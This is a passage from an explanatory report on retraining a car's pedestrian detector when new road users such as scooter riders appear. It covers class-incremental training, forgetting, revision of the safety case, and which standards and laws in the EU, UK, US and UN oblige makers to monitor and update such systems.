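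The network starts with DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder whose parameters Shoeb and colleagues never change. A decoder turns the encoder's output into a detailed map of features. The network represents each category as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions over these features and assigns each pixel to the category that fits it best. The team first trained the decoder and the distributions on 19 categories from Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes.

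To add a category, they freeze all of this and train an extra "head", which consists of a slimmer decoder and a new set of distributions. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \phi_{\text{new}}) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{p(x_i \mid y_i, \phi_{\text{new}})}{\sum_{y'} p(x_i \mid y', \phi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Here $x_i$ is an example with label $y_i$, $\phi_{\text{new}}$ and $\phi_{\text{old}}$ are the new and old distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards correct labels. The second rewards features that are probable under the new category and improbable under all the old ones, which keeps a new "scooter" region away from the regions for "person" and "bicycle".

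Shoeb and colleagues added 16 categories this way, including scooters, skateboards, dogs and shopping trolleys. They scored each category by the area where prediction and truth overlap, as a percentage of the total area covered by either. The new categories averaged 77.8% and the 19 old ones 80.3%. Scooters scored 61.0%, among the lowest of the new categories. The team found that the network generally did worse on small objects because it works at reduced resolution. The test pictures came from the same retrieved collection as the training pictures, so scores may be lower on other streets.

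Freezing preserves the scores that the old parts compute, but adding a head could still reduce accuracy on the old categories, because the model can now assign a new category to pixels it used to label "person". Shoeb and colleagues acknowledge this risk and added the second term to reduce it. They do not compare accuracy on the old categories before and after adding the heads, so the 80.3 does not show whether it fell.

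Each head has about 1.3 million parameters, 4% as many as the original network. Sixteen separate heads would make the network about two thirds larger, so Shoeb and colleagues suggest training several categories together.

A new head can tell two things apart only if the frozen network represents them differently. DINOv2 learned from a broad range of images, but the carmaker's own detector may not detect the board under a rider's feet, and freezing it would preserve that weakness. The carmaker could try a small head first, and retrain the whole network if the head can't separate riders from walkers.

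### Forgetting

If the team trains the old detector further on scooter pictures alone, the detector may get better at detecting riders and worse at detecting everyone else. Engineers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. It happens because the categories share most of the network's parameters, and training adjusts these to reduce errors on the training pictures. If those pictures include no wheelchair users, an adjustment can ruin the detection of wheelchairs without increasing the training error.

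The usual way to preserve the detector's earlier abilities is to mix old pictures into the new training data. Another method penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old categories. Neither guarantees that the detector keeps all of those abilities, so the team also has to test both the old and new versions on the old test set, with its corrected labels.

The team should set a limit on misses for each category before the test and look at every person whom only the new version misses, because two versions with the same total can miss different people. Suppose the test set contains 40,000 people and each version misses 40 of them. The old version finds all 300 wheelchair users, while the new one misses 9 of them, or 3%, but finds 9 more walkers. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, similarly advises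 against releasing an update merely because its average score has improved.

The old test set can reveal regressions only in the kinds of situations it contains. If it has no pictures of children in raincoats, the new version could lose the ability to detect them without anyone noticing. The team can reduce this risk by running the old and new versions on unlabelled recordings from the fleet and having people review the moments when the two disagree.

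### Which old data to keep

Forgetting is a reason to keep old data even when it no longer matches current conditions. People wore far fewer masks once the pandemic had passed, but they still wear them in hospitals and may wear them widely again in the next pandemic. Winter coats disappear every spring and come back in autumn. A developer who deleted masked faces or winter scenes whenever they became rare would have to collect them again later. Storing them costs little by comparison, and the developer can train on fewer of them so that they don't dominate. For testing, the developer can keep images with masks or snow in a separate set and score it separately, so that the average on current data doesn't hide a drop in performance on those images.

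Old data does harm when a new law has made its labels false, so the team has to correct the labels or remove the data from training. If the authorities replace a sign with a new design, the old examples stay useful until the last old sign is gone. After that, they take up training effort and could lead the network to mistake a similar new sign for the old one.

When a road sign becomes obsolete, the team can exclude its label and keep the rest of the image, which still contains correctly labelled pedestrians and cars. Each label could record the period and region in which it is valid, since a sign abolished in one country may still be in force in a neighbouring one. The team should also archive the obsolete examples, because an investigator may later need to know what an older version of the model had learned.

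### What a retrained detector reopens in the safety case

Salay and colleagues wanted developers to be able to retrain a perception component without rewriting the whole safety case. Their argument starts with a limit on the probability of a crash caused by the component's mistakes. It divides this limit among hazardous scenarios, and for each scenario it multiplies three probabilities:

$$P(\text{crash}) \le P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{mistakes} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{mistakes, scenario}).$$

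The middle term is the probability of a hazardous sequence of mistakes. It is derived separately for conditions such as rain or crowding, using the miss rate on single frames, which engineers can measure with a test set.

In the worked example, a car approaches a stopped car and uses a LiDAR detector that delivers ten frames a second. According to simulation and physics, a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55. The detector missed 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Adding a margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%. The crowded rate rose more because the test set had only 67 crowded frames, compared with 1,479 ordinary ones. At these higher rates, the probability of a hazardous sequence was about 0.001% in ordinary scenes and 0.2% in crowded ones. Although crowded scenes made up about 4% of driving, they accounted for almost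 nine tenths of the calculated risk. If the team had tested as many crowded frames as ordinary ones and found the same 4.5% miss rate, the total calculated risk would have been less than an eighth as large with the same detector.

The example assumes that misses in successive frames are independent, which Salay and colleagues say is wrong for unusual cars. If the 6.7% consisted entirely of cars that the detector misses in every frame, the probability of a hazardous sequence would be 6.7% instead of 0.001%. The detector might well miss a new kind of road user in every frame, so the carmaker can't simply apply the old calculation to scooter riders.

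According to Salay and colleagues, engineers who retrain a detector only have to recheck its miss rates on single frames. They can reuse the test sets and recalculate the higher-level claims automatically. This is because the rest of the argument depends on the detector's task, not on the particular detector. But adding a new category changes the task. The table applies the structure of their argument to the carmaker's case.

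| Part of the argument | Retrained with the same categories | Retrained with "scooter rider" added |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates on single frames | Measure again | Measure again, and add rates for riders |
| Test sets | Reuse while they still represent the street | Relabel, and add real encounters with riders |
| Hazardous scenarios and mistakes | No change | Add riders who cross the car's path, including riders labelled "pedestrian" |
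| Frequency of each scenario | No change unless traffic has changed | Count riders on the street |
| Probability that mistakes lead to a crash | No change | Simulate again at riders' speeds |
| Limit on the total risk | Check the recalculated total against it | Divide it again to make room for the new scenarios |

Reusing a test set also makes it more likely that an unsafe detector will pass by luck, a risk that is missing from the argument. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing the test of 3,000 riders. If the team retrains ten times, and each version has that same miss rate and misses riders independently of the others, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The team should therefore use one test set during development and save another for the final decision.

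More recent work applies this kind of partial review to products that change all the time. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends an impact analysis for every safety-relevant change. Small changes may need only targeted tests, while a change to core behaviour may require evaluating the whole system again. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds a pattern in which developers compare each version's safety with its predecessor's, using dated evidence that they can trace to both. For the carmaker, showing that a new version is as safe as the last is useful for walkers but not for scooter riders, because the last version's handling of scooter riders was what needed repair.

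ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, makes such reviews part of a product's life cycle. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) describe how its clauses fit together in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*. Clause 11 covers the collection, labelling and maintenance of data, clause 12 covers testing, and clause 8 covers the safety argument. Clause 14 extends the process into operation, where engineers check whether the safety requirements and argument are still valid. If not, they return to an earlier stage. By contrast, AMLAS, the method from York that SMIRK's makers followed, concentrates on development, according to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025).

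Few companies seem to work this way yet. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed 18 specialists, most of them in Sweden and Germany. Some knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations mostly had no formal process for following it. One participant said that it makes no sense to compile a safety case for each of thousands of updates. Another said that staff still gather the evidence by hand from different places. The sample is small and the interviews covered the industry's habits in general, but they suggest that many teams could not quickly find which claims a retrained detector affects. A register that links each assumption to its evidence would shorten that search.

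Some researchers hope to renew certification automatically. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will develop, finds little direct evidence that automatic renewal works for continuously updated systems. It also notes that studies of careful adaptation do not show that an updated model keeps every property of the old one.

### Releasing the new version

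Once the carmaker has completed the amended safety case and obtained any required regulatory approval, it can release the new detector in stages. It might first run the new detector in some cars while the old version still controls the brake, and compare the two. Then it activates the new version in a few hundred cars, checks for missed riders and needless braking, and extends the release if the results stay within limits set beforehand.

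The team also needs a way to return to the old version if the new one brakes for shadows or misses wheelchair users. The old version still labels scooter riders as pedestrians, so the command that reinstalls it must also bring back the lower city speed or any other restriction that made it acceptable.

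## Who is obliged to monitor and to update, under standards and law

Relabelling an archive, collecting thousands of encounters with scooter riders and testing a new detector are expensive for a carmaker. What the company sells largely determines whether anyone can force it to do this work. In this invented example, the carmaker's emergency brake only supports a human driver, so most of the new rules on automated driving do not apply to it. They would apply to a driverless taxi with the same detector.

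The duties also differ in what they require. A maker may have to monitor its fleet, report what it finds, assess the risk or repair the vehicle. A maker that has to report a finding does not always have to repair the vehicle.

### Standards that makers follow by choice

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when nothing is broken, comes closest to describing the scooter problem. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires makers to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires field monitoring during operation, to check that estimate and to identify new risks as the context changes. A maker that tracks only faults in its own cars would not fulfil the second purpose.

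A standard binds only companies that claim to follow it, or whose customers or regulators insist on it. Ignoring clause 13 is not in itself illegal, although a court might use the standard to judge what a careful maker would have done.

ISO/PAS 8800 is more specific about data. In ISO's published contents list, clause 11.4.9, "Dataset maintenance", takes up at most a page, while clause 14, on measures during operation, takes up about ten. Clause 14's headings include periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, field data collection, field risk evaluation, countermeasures, and "AI re-training, re-validation, re-approval and re-deployment". These headings match most of the steps in the scooter example, but they do not specify when a maker must retrain and when it may choose another countermeasure.

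The introduction suggests that makers have a lot of freedom. It explains that AI changes too fast, and its uses in vehicles vary too much, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable risk. The document therefore offers principles that each project uses to build its own argument.

Some duties begin before release. In Hawkins's paraphrase, developers must identify safety requirements that support the measures taken during operation. They should also find architectural measures against weaknesses discovered only after deployment. For the carmaker, this could have meant designing the car in 2017 to save randomly chosen recordings or accept a lower speed limit over the air. Without such provisions, the team might have been unable in 2019 to do what it knew was required.

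The document applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it covers both the brake and the taxi. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full International Standard. ISO already lists it for revision.

Two other standards, both voluntary, cover automated driving but not an emergency brake. UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) requires a safety case with performance indicators, and the maker is expected to keep the case valid throughout the product's life. It does not prescribe a test or an amount of data. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification from 2025, covers the design and validation of automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them.

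Under all four documents, a change in street conditions can undermine the safety argument for a car even if the car itself has not changed. A maker that notices such a change and does nothing can no longer honestly claim to follow the documents.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum for vehicle regulations voted to adopt the rules on 24 June 2026. The vote did not put them into force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July still lists the text as a draft, "UN Regulation No. [185]". It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

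The regulation has a counterpart, Global Technical Regulation 26, for countries such as the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an account by a law firm, explains that the UN regulation is binding in countries that apply it, and that these countries recognise each other's approvals. The global regulation is a template without legal force until a country adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a signatory is expected to start the process of adopting it, but can notify the forum that it is unable to.

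Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task within their ODD, such as driverless taxis but not emergency braking. The maker must present a safety case and show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. After release, it must monitor the system's performance and report significant safety events. UN News (2026) adds that auditors check the maker's safety management over the system's full life cycle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page from a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarizes the global counterpart and likewise describes monitoring over the life of the vehicles.

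Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* quote Japan's representative as saying that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This matters because a fixed test can't detect coverage loss. A car that avoided a pedestrian dummy on a test track in 2018 will avoid the same dummy in 2026, however much the street has changed. UN Regulation 152, for emergency brakes, uses tests of this kind, with targets representing cars, pedestrians and cyclists. The invented brake could keep passing them as long as its parts worked.

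An automated driving system must avoid collisions with "safety-relevant objects" and comply with traffic law, according to Inside Global Tech. A scooter rider is such an object even if the dataset contains none, and a new cycle lane changes what the car must do to comply with the law. A vehicle can therefore stop meeting these requirements even though it has not changed.

What happens then is less clear. In October 2026 the European Commission circulated a list of possible amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The list includes "explicit feedback loops from findings to corrective action and approval review", which suggests that the Commission finds this link too weak or too vague in the first version. It also includes a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet. Makers may wait some time for the answer, since a request for a mandate to amend the rules, also on GlobalAutoRegs,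 sets January 2029 as the latest date for final drafts.

### What a monitoring duty can miss

Makers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. In October 2026 the United Kingdom complained that the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent and that the reporting thresholds did not fit well with the categories for systemic problems.

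One threshold under discussion is *delta-V*, the change in a vehicle's speed during a crash. It works reasonably well for collisions between cars. But when a 1,500 kg car hits a scooter rider at 31 km/h, as in the earlier example of late braking, the impact slows the car by less than 2 km/h if the rider and scooter together weigh 95 kg. A rule based on delta-V alone would miss this collision, which could kill the rider, so collisions with people outside the car need a separate reporting criterion.

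The Commission also wants makers to track near misses and other warning signs. It tested two indicators on SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving, using 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The AUROC for separating crashes from normal driving was 0.883 for distance to the vehicle ahead and 0.832 for time to collision. Distance to the vehicle ahead would hardly help with a rider who comes from the side. Time to collision might, but the maker could not tell from a poor value that the dataset was out of date.

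In the Netherlands, de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) argue in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* that monitoring can detect when new forms of mobility have changed traffic enough to require an update of the driving system. But their own method, StreetWise, uses lists of detected objects instead of raw sensor data, partly because the lists take up about a hundredth of the space. Scooter riders would appear in these lists as pedestrians, so a manufacturer could send the lists to an authority for years without either noticing the scooters.

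It can also be unclear which company has to monitor coverage. The United Kingdom has examined whether suppliers could get approval for a driving system separately from the car. Its paper lists benefits, such as avoiding repeated assessments, as well as the risks of withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. With scooters, the supplier might have the training data while the carmaker has the recordings from the road, so neither could calculate the coverage loss alone.

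UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance in which the system steers and brakes but a person remains responsible. It has a section on monitoring the system's operation, so a steering assistant comes with a monitoring duty that a simple emergency brake lacks, even if both use the same camera and detector.

### European and British law

The EU already has its own law for four uses of fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, and compliance is a condition of approval. It requires a safety management system, yearly reports on how the vehicles perform in service, and reports of serious occurrences within a month. Inside Global Tech predicted that the EU would add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after the vote in Geneva.

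Owners of cars with the older emergency brake have to rely on Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval. It requires a maker to correct vehicles that do not conform to the rules, and to inform the authorities if a vehicle presents a serious risk. The brake still conforms, because it would still pass the same tests. If cars with this brake began to hit scooter riders regularly, the serious-risk provision might apply, but a maker could argue that a brake that prevents many collisions but not all is not itself the source of the risk.

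The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with a changing world most directly. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances intended for it. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle *continues* to pass. If the arrival of scooters makes a car unsafe on its usual streets, the car no longer passes, even though it has not changed. The company has then failed in its responsibility, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

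The Act also obliges the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and to publish regular reports. This could reveal a problem that several companies share, such as a type of road user missing from all their datasets. But much of the Act depends on further regulations, and the government has planned to start the full scheme only in the second half of 2027.

### American recall law

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no authority approves them before sale. Federal safety standards apply to a vehicle when it is made and first sold, so later changes in traffic do not affect whether it complies. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

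A vehicle can meet every standard and still be defective. Once a maker decides that a defect affects safety, it must notify NHTSA within five working days, then tell the owners and provide a free remedy. This duty applies to automatic emergency braking as well as to robotaxis.

Whether an outdated dataset is a defect remains open. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers a significant number of failures in normal operation. Driving past scooters is normal operation in many cities today, which favours treating late braking for them as a defect. The court excluded failures from ordinary ageing and wear, but a maker would probably struggle to rely on that exclusion, because the dataset has not worn out or changed since the day of sale.

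Waymo's recalls over floods and construction zones support the broader reading. Nothing in those cars had broken either, and the company recalled them because of how they handled their surroundings. But floods and traffic cones were already familiar when Waymo designed its software. A maker whose cars mishandled scooters could argue that scooters were a new hazard, and that its product was reasonable for the streets as they were when it was designed. The statutory test is whether the risk is unreasonable, so the answer could depend on how many people the cars had hurt and how long the maker had known about the problem.

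NHTSA also orders companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving or with driver assistance that both steers and controls speed. Under the 2025 version of the order, companies must report serious crashes within five days. The order's definition of a vulnerable road user includes anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, so it covered scooter riders without an amendment and would cover riders of new devices too. But the order applies only to crashes, so it does not require a maker to count the riders its cars encounter without a crash.

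Stricter American rules may not come soon. GlobalAutoRegs lists an NHTSA project to update the agency's voluntary guidance on automated driving, with possible chapters on data monitoring and on "continuous safety monitoring and post-deployment enhancement". The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act comes closest to requiring that data be kept current. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 10 requires training, validation and test data that are "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and take account of the setting in which people will use it. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate "continuous compliance" with the Act's technical requirements, including Article 10.

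Together, these articles can be read as requiring a dataset to remain representative, so that the arrival of scooters or masks puts an unaltered system in breach. The word "continuous" supports this reading. But the wording of Article 10 is about the development of datasets, which suggests that it only governs how developers choose their data. On that reading, a dataset that was representative in 2019 has permanently met the requirement, and the provider must look to the articles on accuracy and robustness instead.

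Even under the first reading, the provider does not have to collect new pictures. Article 20 requires a provider whose system no longer conforms to bring it back into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. For example, a company could switch off its face recognition for people in masks and leave the dataset unchanged.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change to the system that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Retraining a detector with a new category could therefore require a new assessment, but leaving it outdated as the world changes could not. This discourages retraining, though the Act reduces the disincentive by exempting changes that the provider of a learning system specified in advance.

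Little of this applies directly to vehicles, because Article 2 excludes products under the EU's vehicle approval laws from almost the whole Act. The Commission must, however, take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Those requirements include Article 10 on data but not Article 72 on monitoring, which belongs to a different chapter. Future EU rules could therefore require carmakers to use representative data without requiring the monitoring needed to check that it stays representative.

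Face recognition is only partly covered. Software that searches a crowd for wanted people is high-risk, but software that only confirms that a traveller matches a passport is exempt from the biometric category, even though NIST measured the effect of masks on this second task.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

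### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical device makers have a more practical arrangement. In 2022 Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The maker can later make the planned changes without a new application, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the predetermined change control plan for AI software into a description of the changes, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of their effects. The protocol describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. For example, if the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays expects hospitals to buy new scanners, its plan could include collecting images from each new scanner model, a fixed test set, a minimum accuracy and a way to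 return to the old version of the software.

Such a plan would suit changes in appearance and frequency, which a maker can describe in advance. New categories are harder to plan for. If the X-ray software had to recognise a kind of implant invented after approval, the change might alter the device's use and require a new application. A carmaker could get advance approval to add new car models to its data, but "any future road user" would be too vague for a regulator to judge. A plan for "people standing on powered devices" might have been specific enough in 2017.

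The plan is voluntary, and it permits updates but does not require them. A maker that never retrains its model does not violate an approved plan merely by leaving it unused. The plan removes one reason for delay, which helps only if the maker wants to update. With or without a plan, makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused.

Combined with the continuing responsibility in the British Act, it would mean that the company had to keep the vehicle safe on streets as they are now and already had the regulator's consent to the most likely repair.

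### Does anyone have to collect new data?

These instruments require makers to monitor, to report, or to keep the risk acceptable, and let makers choose how. In their public wording, none of them clearly requires makers to collect new training data when the world changes. The heading "Dataset maintenance" in ISO/PAS 8800 and the word "representative" in the AI Act come closest to such a requirement.

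A duty to keep the risk acceptable nevertheless forces makers to collect some data. Suppose the carmaker does not retrain its detector and instead raises the maximum speed its planner assumes for pedestrians. It still needs data from encounters with scooter riders to show that the car now avoids them. If it keeps its cars out of districts with scooters, it has to count encounters to show that the cars no longer meet any. New data is unnecessary only if the maker withdraws the function completely.

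An explicit duty would therefore mainly extend the present duties to training data and set a deadline. The best argument for it is that several present duties depend on what the maker knows. An American maker has to act once it learns of a defect, but a company that never looks for scooter riders in its recordings may take years to learn that its system has a defect. A duty to collect data every year would make it harder for makers to avoid acting by not looking.

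Vehicle law already imposes a similar duty for cybersecurity. UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a process for assessing whether their protection still works against newly discovered attacks. De Gelder and colleagues apply the same reasoning to traffic and consider ongoing data collection necessary to keep safety assessments up to date, though their institute, TNO, offers a scenario database for that purpose.

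A legal duty on all makers to collect and share data on new road users could also help small companies, because each would need to collect only part of the data. A maker with few cars may not encounter enough riders for a test in a reasonable time. De Gelder and colleagues describe a reporting system in which makers and regulators share scenarios and lessons. Without an obligation, companies have an incentive to wait for others to collect the data.

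However, more data is often the wrong fix. Gilroy and colleagues improved scooter detection without adding training images, and the carmaker might gain most by using its radar to measure speed. A law requiring 10,000 new images a year would make companies spend money on annotation even when the fault was in the planner. Companies could also meet the requirement with images that add little variety, such as thousands of frames from a dozen encounters or thousands of faces in the same blue mask.

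Collecting more data also intrudes on other people, because every additional street recording shows passers-by who never agreed to it. And a rule about labelled categories may not suit future systems. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task. Such a model may have no list of road users to add scooters to, although its training data would still need to include them.

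The objections to a fixed quota of training data are much stronger than those to a duty to count road users by category. Labelling a random sample large enough to reveal a new type of road user that makes up 0.1% of traffic takes about 50 hours. A maker needs that information to choose any response, including doing nothing. A sensible law would therefore require the count. A maker that found a new category would have to either collect data on it or show the authority how another measure keeps the risk acceptable. If the maker did neither, the authority could restrict the function.

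### Old cars, closed makers and refused updates

A car can stay on the road for decades, far longer than most companies support a version of their software. American law limits the free remedy to vehicles first bought no more than 15 years before the recall notice. For older vehicles, the maker must still announce a defect but can charge for the repair. The UN rules on automated driving and the British Act set no comparable age limit on the duty to monitor or to keep the vehicle safe, but a maker can end support by switching off the automated function.

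UN Regulation 156 obliges makers to manage software updates securely and to check their effect on the type approval, without requiring them to provide any updates. An old car may lack the computing power for a new detector, in which case the maker would have to replace hardware or restrict the function.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive puts some pressure on makers to update their products, though it does not itself require updates. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can usually defend itself by showing that a product became defective only after its sale, but this defence fails if the cause was a missing software update that was necessary for safety and within the maker's control. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product was put on the market, so someone hit by a twelve-year-old car with an outdated detector would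 usually be too late to claim.

If the maker has closed, there may be nobody to sue and nobody to retrain the network. Under American law, a maker that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy reorganisation keeps its recall duties, which take priority over some of its other debts. Besides money, a successor would need the dataset, the label guide, the training software and the keys that cars use to recognise a genuine update in order to repair the detector. A regulator could require makers to deposit these with a third party before sale, as some buyers of business software require for source code, but none of the instruments described here plainly does so.

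Some owners will refuse an update, perhaps because they distrust it or want to avoid a trip to the workshop. American recall law obliges the maker to offer the repair but does not force the owner to accept it. Similarly, under the liability directive, a maker does not control an update that an owner declines to install.

For automated driving, the maker has a stronger option. A British paper of October 2026 describes "remote termination", which disables an automated feature until somebody lifts the order. A company could use it on cars that still had the old detector after a deadline, and their owners would have to drive themselves. Disabling an emergency brake because the owner refused an update would put pedestrians at greater risk. The maker can only keep the old version running, remind the owner, and hope that the authority makes the update part of the regular roadworthiness inspection.

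### Duties by instrument

| Instrument | Who is bound | Main duties | For how long | Legal force and status | Can a changed world alone put an unaltered product in breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448, clause 13 | Makers that adopt it | Watch, identify new risks | While the system operates | Voluntary | Yes, if the maker ignores the new risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800, clauses 11 and 14 | Makers that adopt it | Maintain data, watch, assess, respond | While the system operates | Voluntary, listed for revision | Yes, if the safety argument fails and the maker does not respond |
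| UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 | Makers of automated vehicles that adopt them | Keep the safety case valid | Life of the product | Voluntary | Yes, on the same condition |
| UN Regulation 185 | Makers of automated driving systems | Watch, report, maintain the safety case | Life of the vehicles | Draft until at least the end of January 2027, then a condition of approval where applied | Probably, but the link to repair is unclear |
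| Global Technical Regulation 26 | Nobody directly | Same as Regulation 185 | Life of the vehicles | Template for national law | Only under national law |
| UN Regulation 171 | Makers of driver assistance | Watch | While the system is in service | Condition of approval where applied | Unclear |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Makers of fully automated vehicles | Watch, report yearly and after serious occurrences | While the vehicles are in service | Law and condition of approval | Probably |
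| EU Regulation 2018/858 | Makers of all approved vehicles | Correct non-conforming vehicles, report serious risks | No fixed end | Law | Only if the vehicle presents a serious risk |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The company responsible for each authorised vehicle | Ensure that the vehicle still passes the self-driving test | As long as the authorisation lasts | Law, full scheme planned for late 2027 | Yes |
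| US recall law | Makers of all vehicles | Report and repair safety defects | Free remedy for 15 years | Law | Possibly, as a defect but not as a violation of a standard |
| US crash reporting order | Makers and operators of automated driving and certain driver assistance | Report crashes | While the order is in force | Binding order | No, it only creates a duty to report |
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk AI, with vehicles mostly excluded | Representative data, monitoring, correction | Life of the system | Law, duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Arguably |
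| FDA change control plan | Device makers that choose to have one | Follow the agreed protocol when updating | As long as the maker uses the plan | Voluntary, binding on changes made under it | No, the plan permits updates but does not order them |
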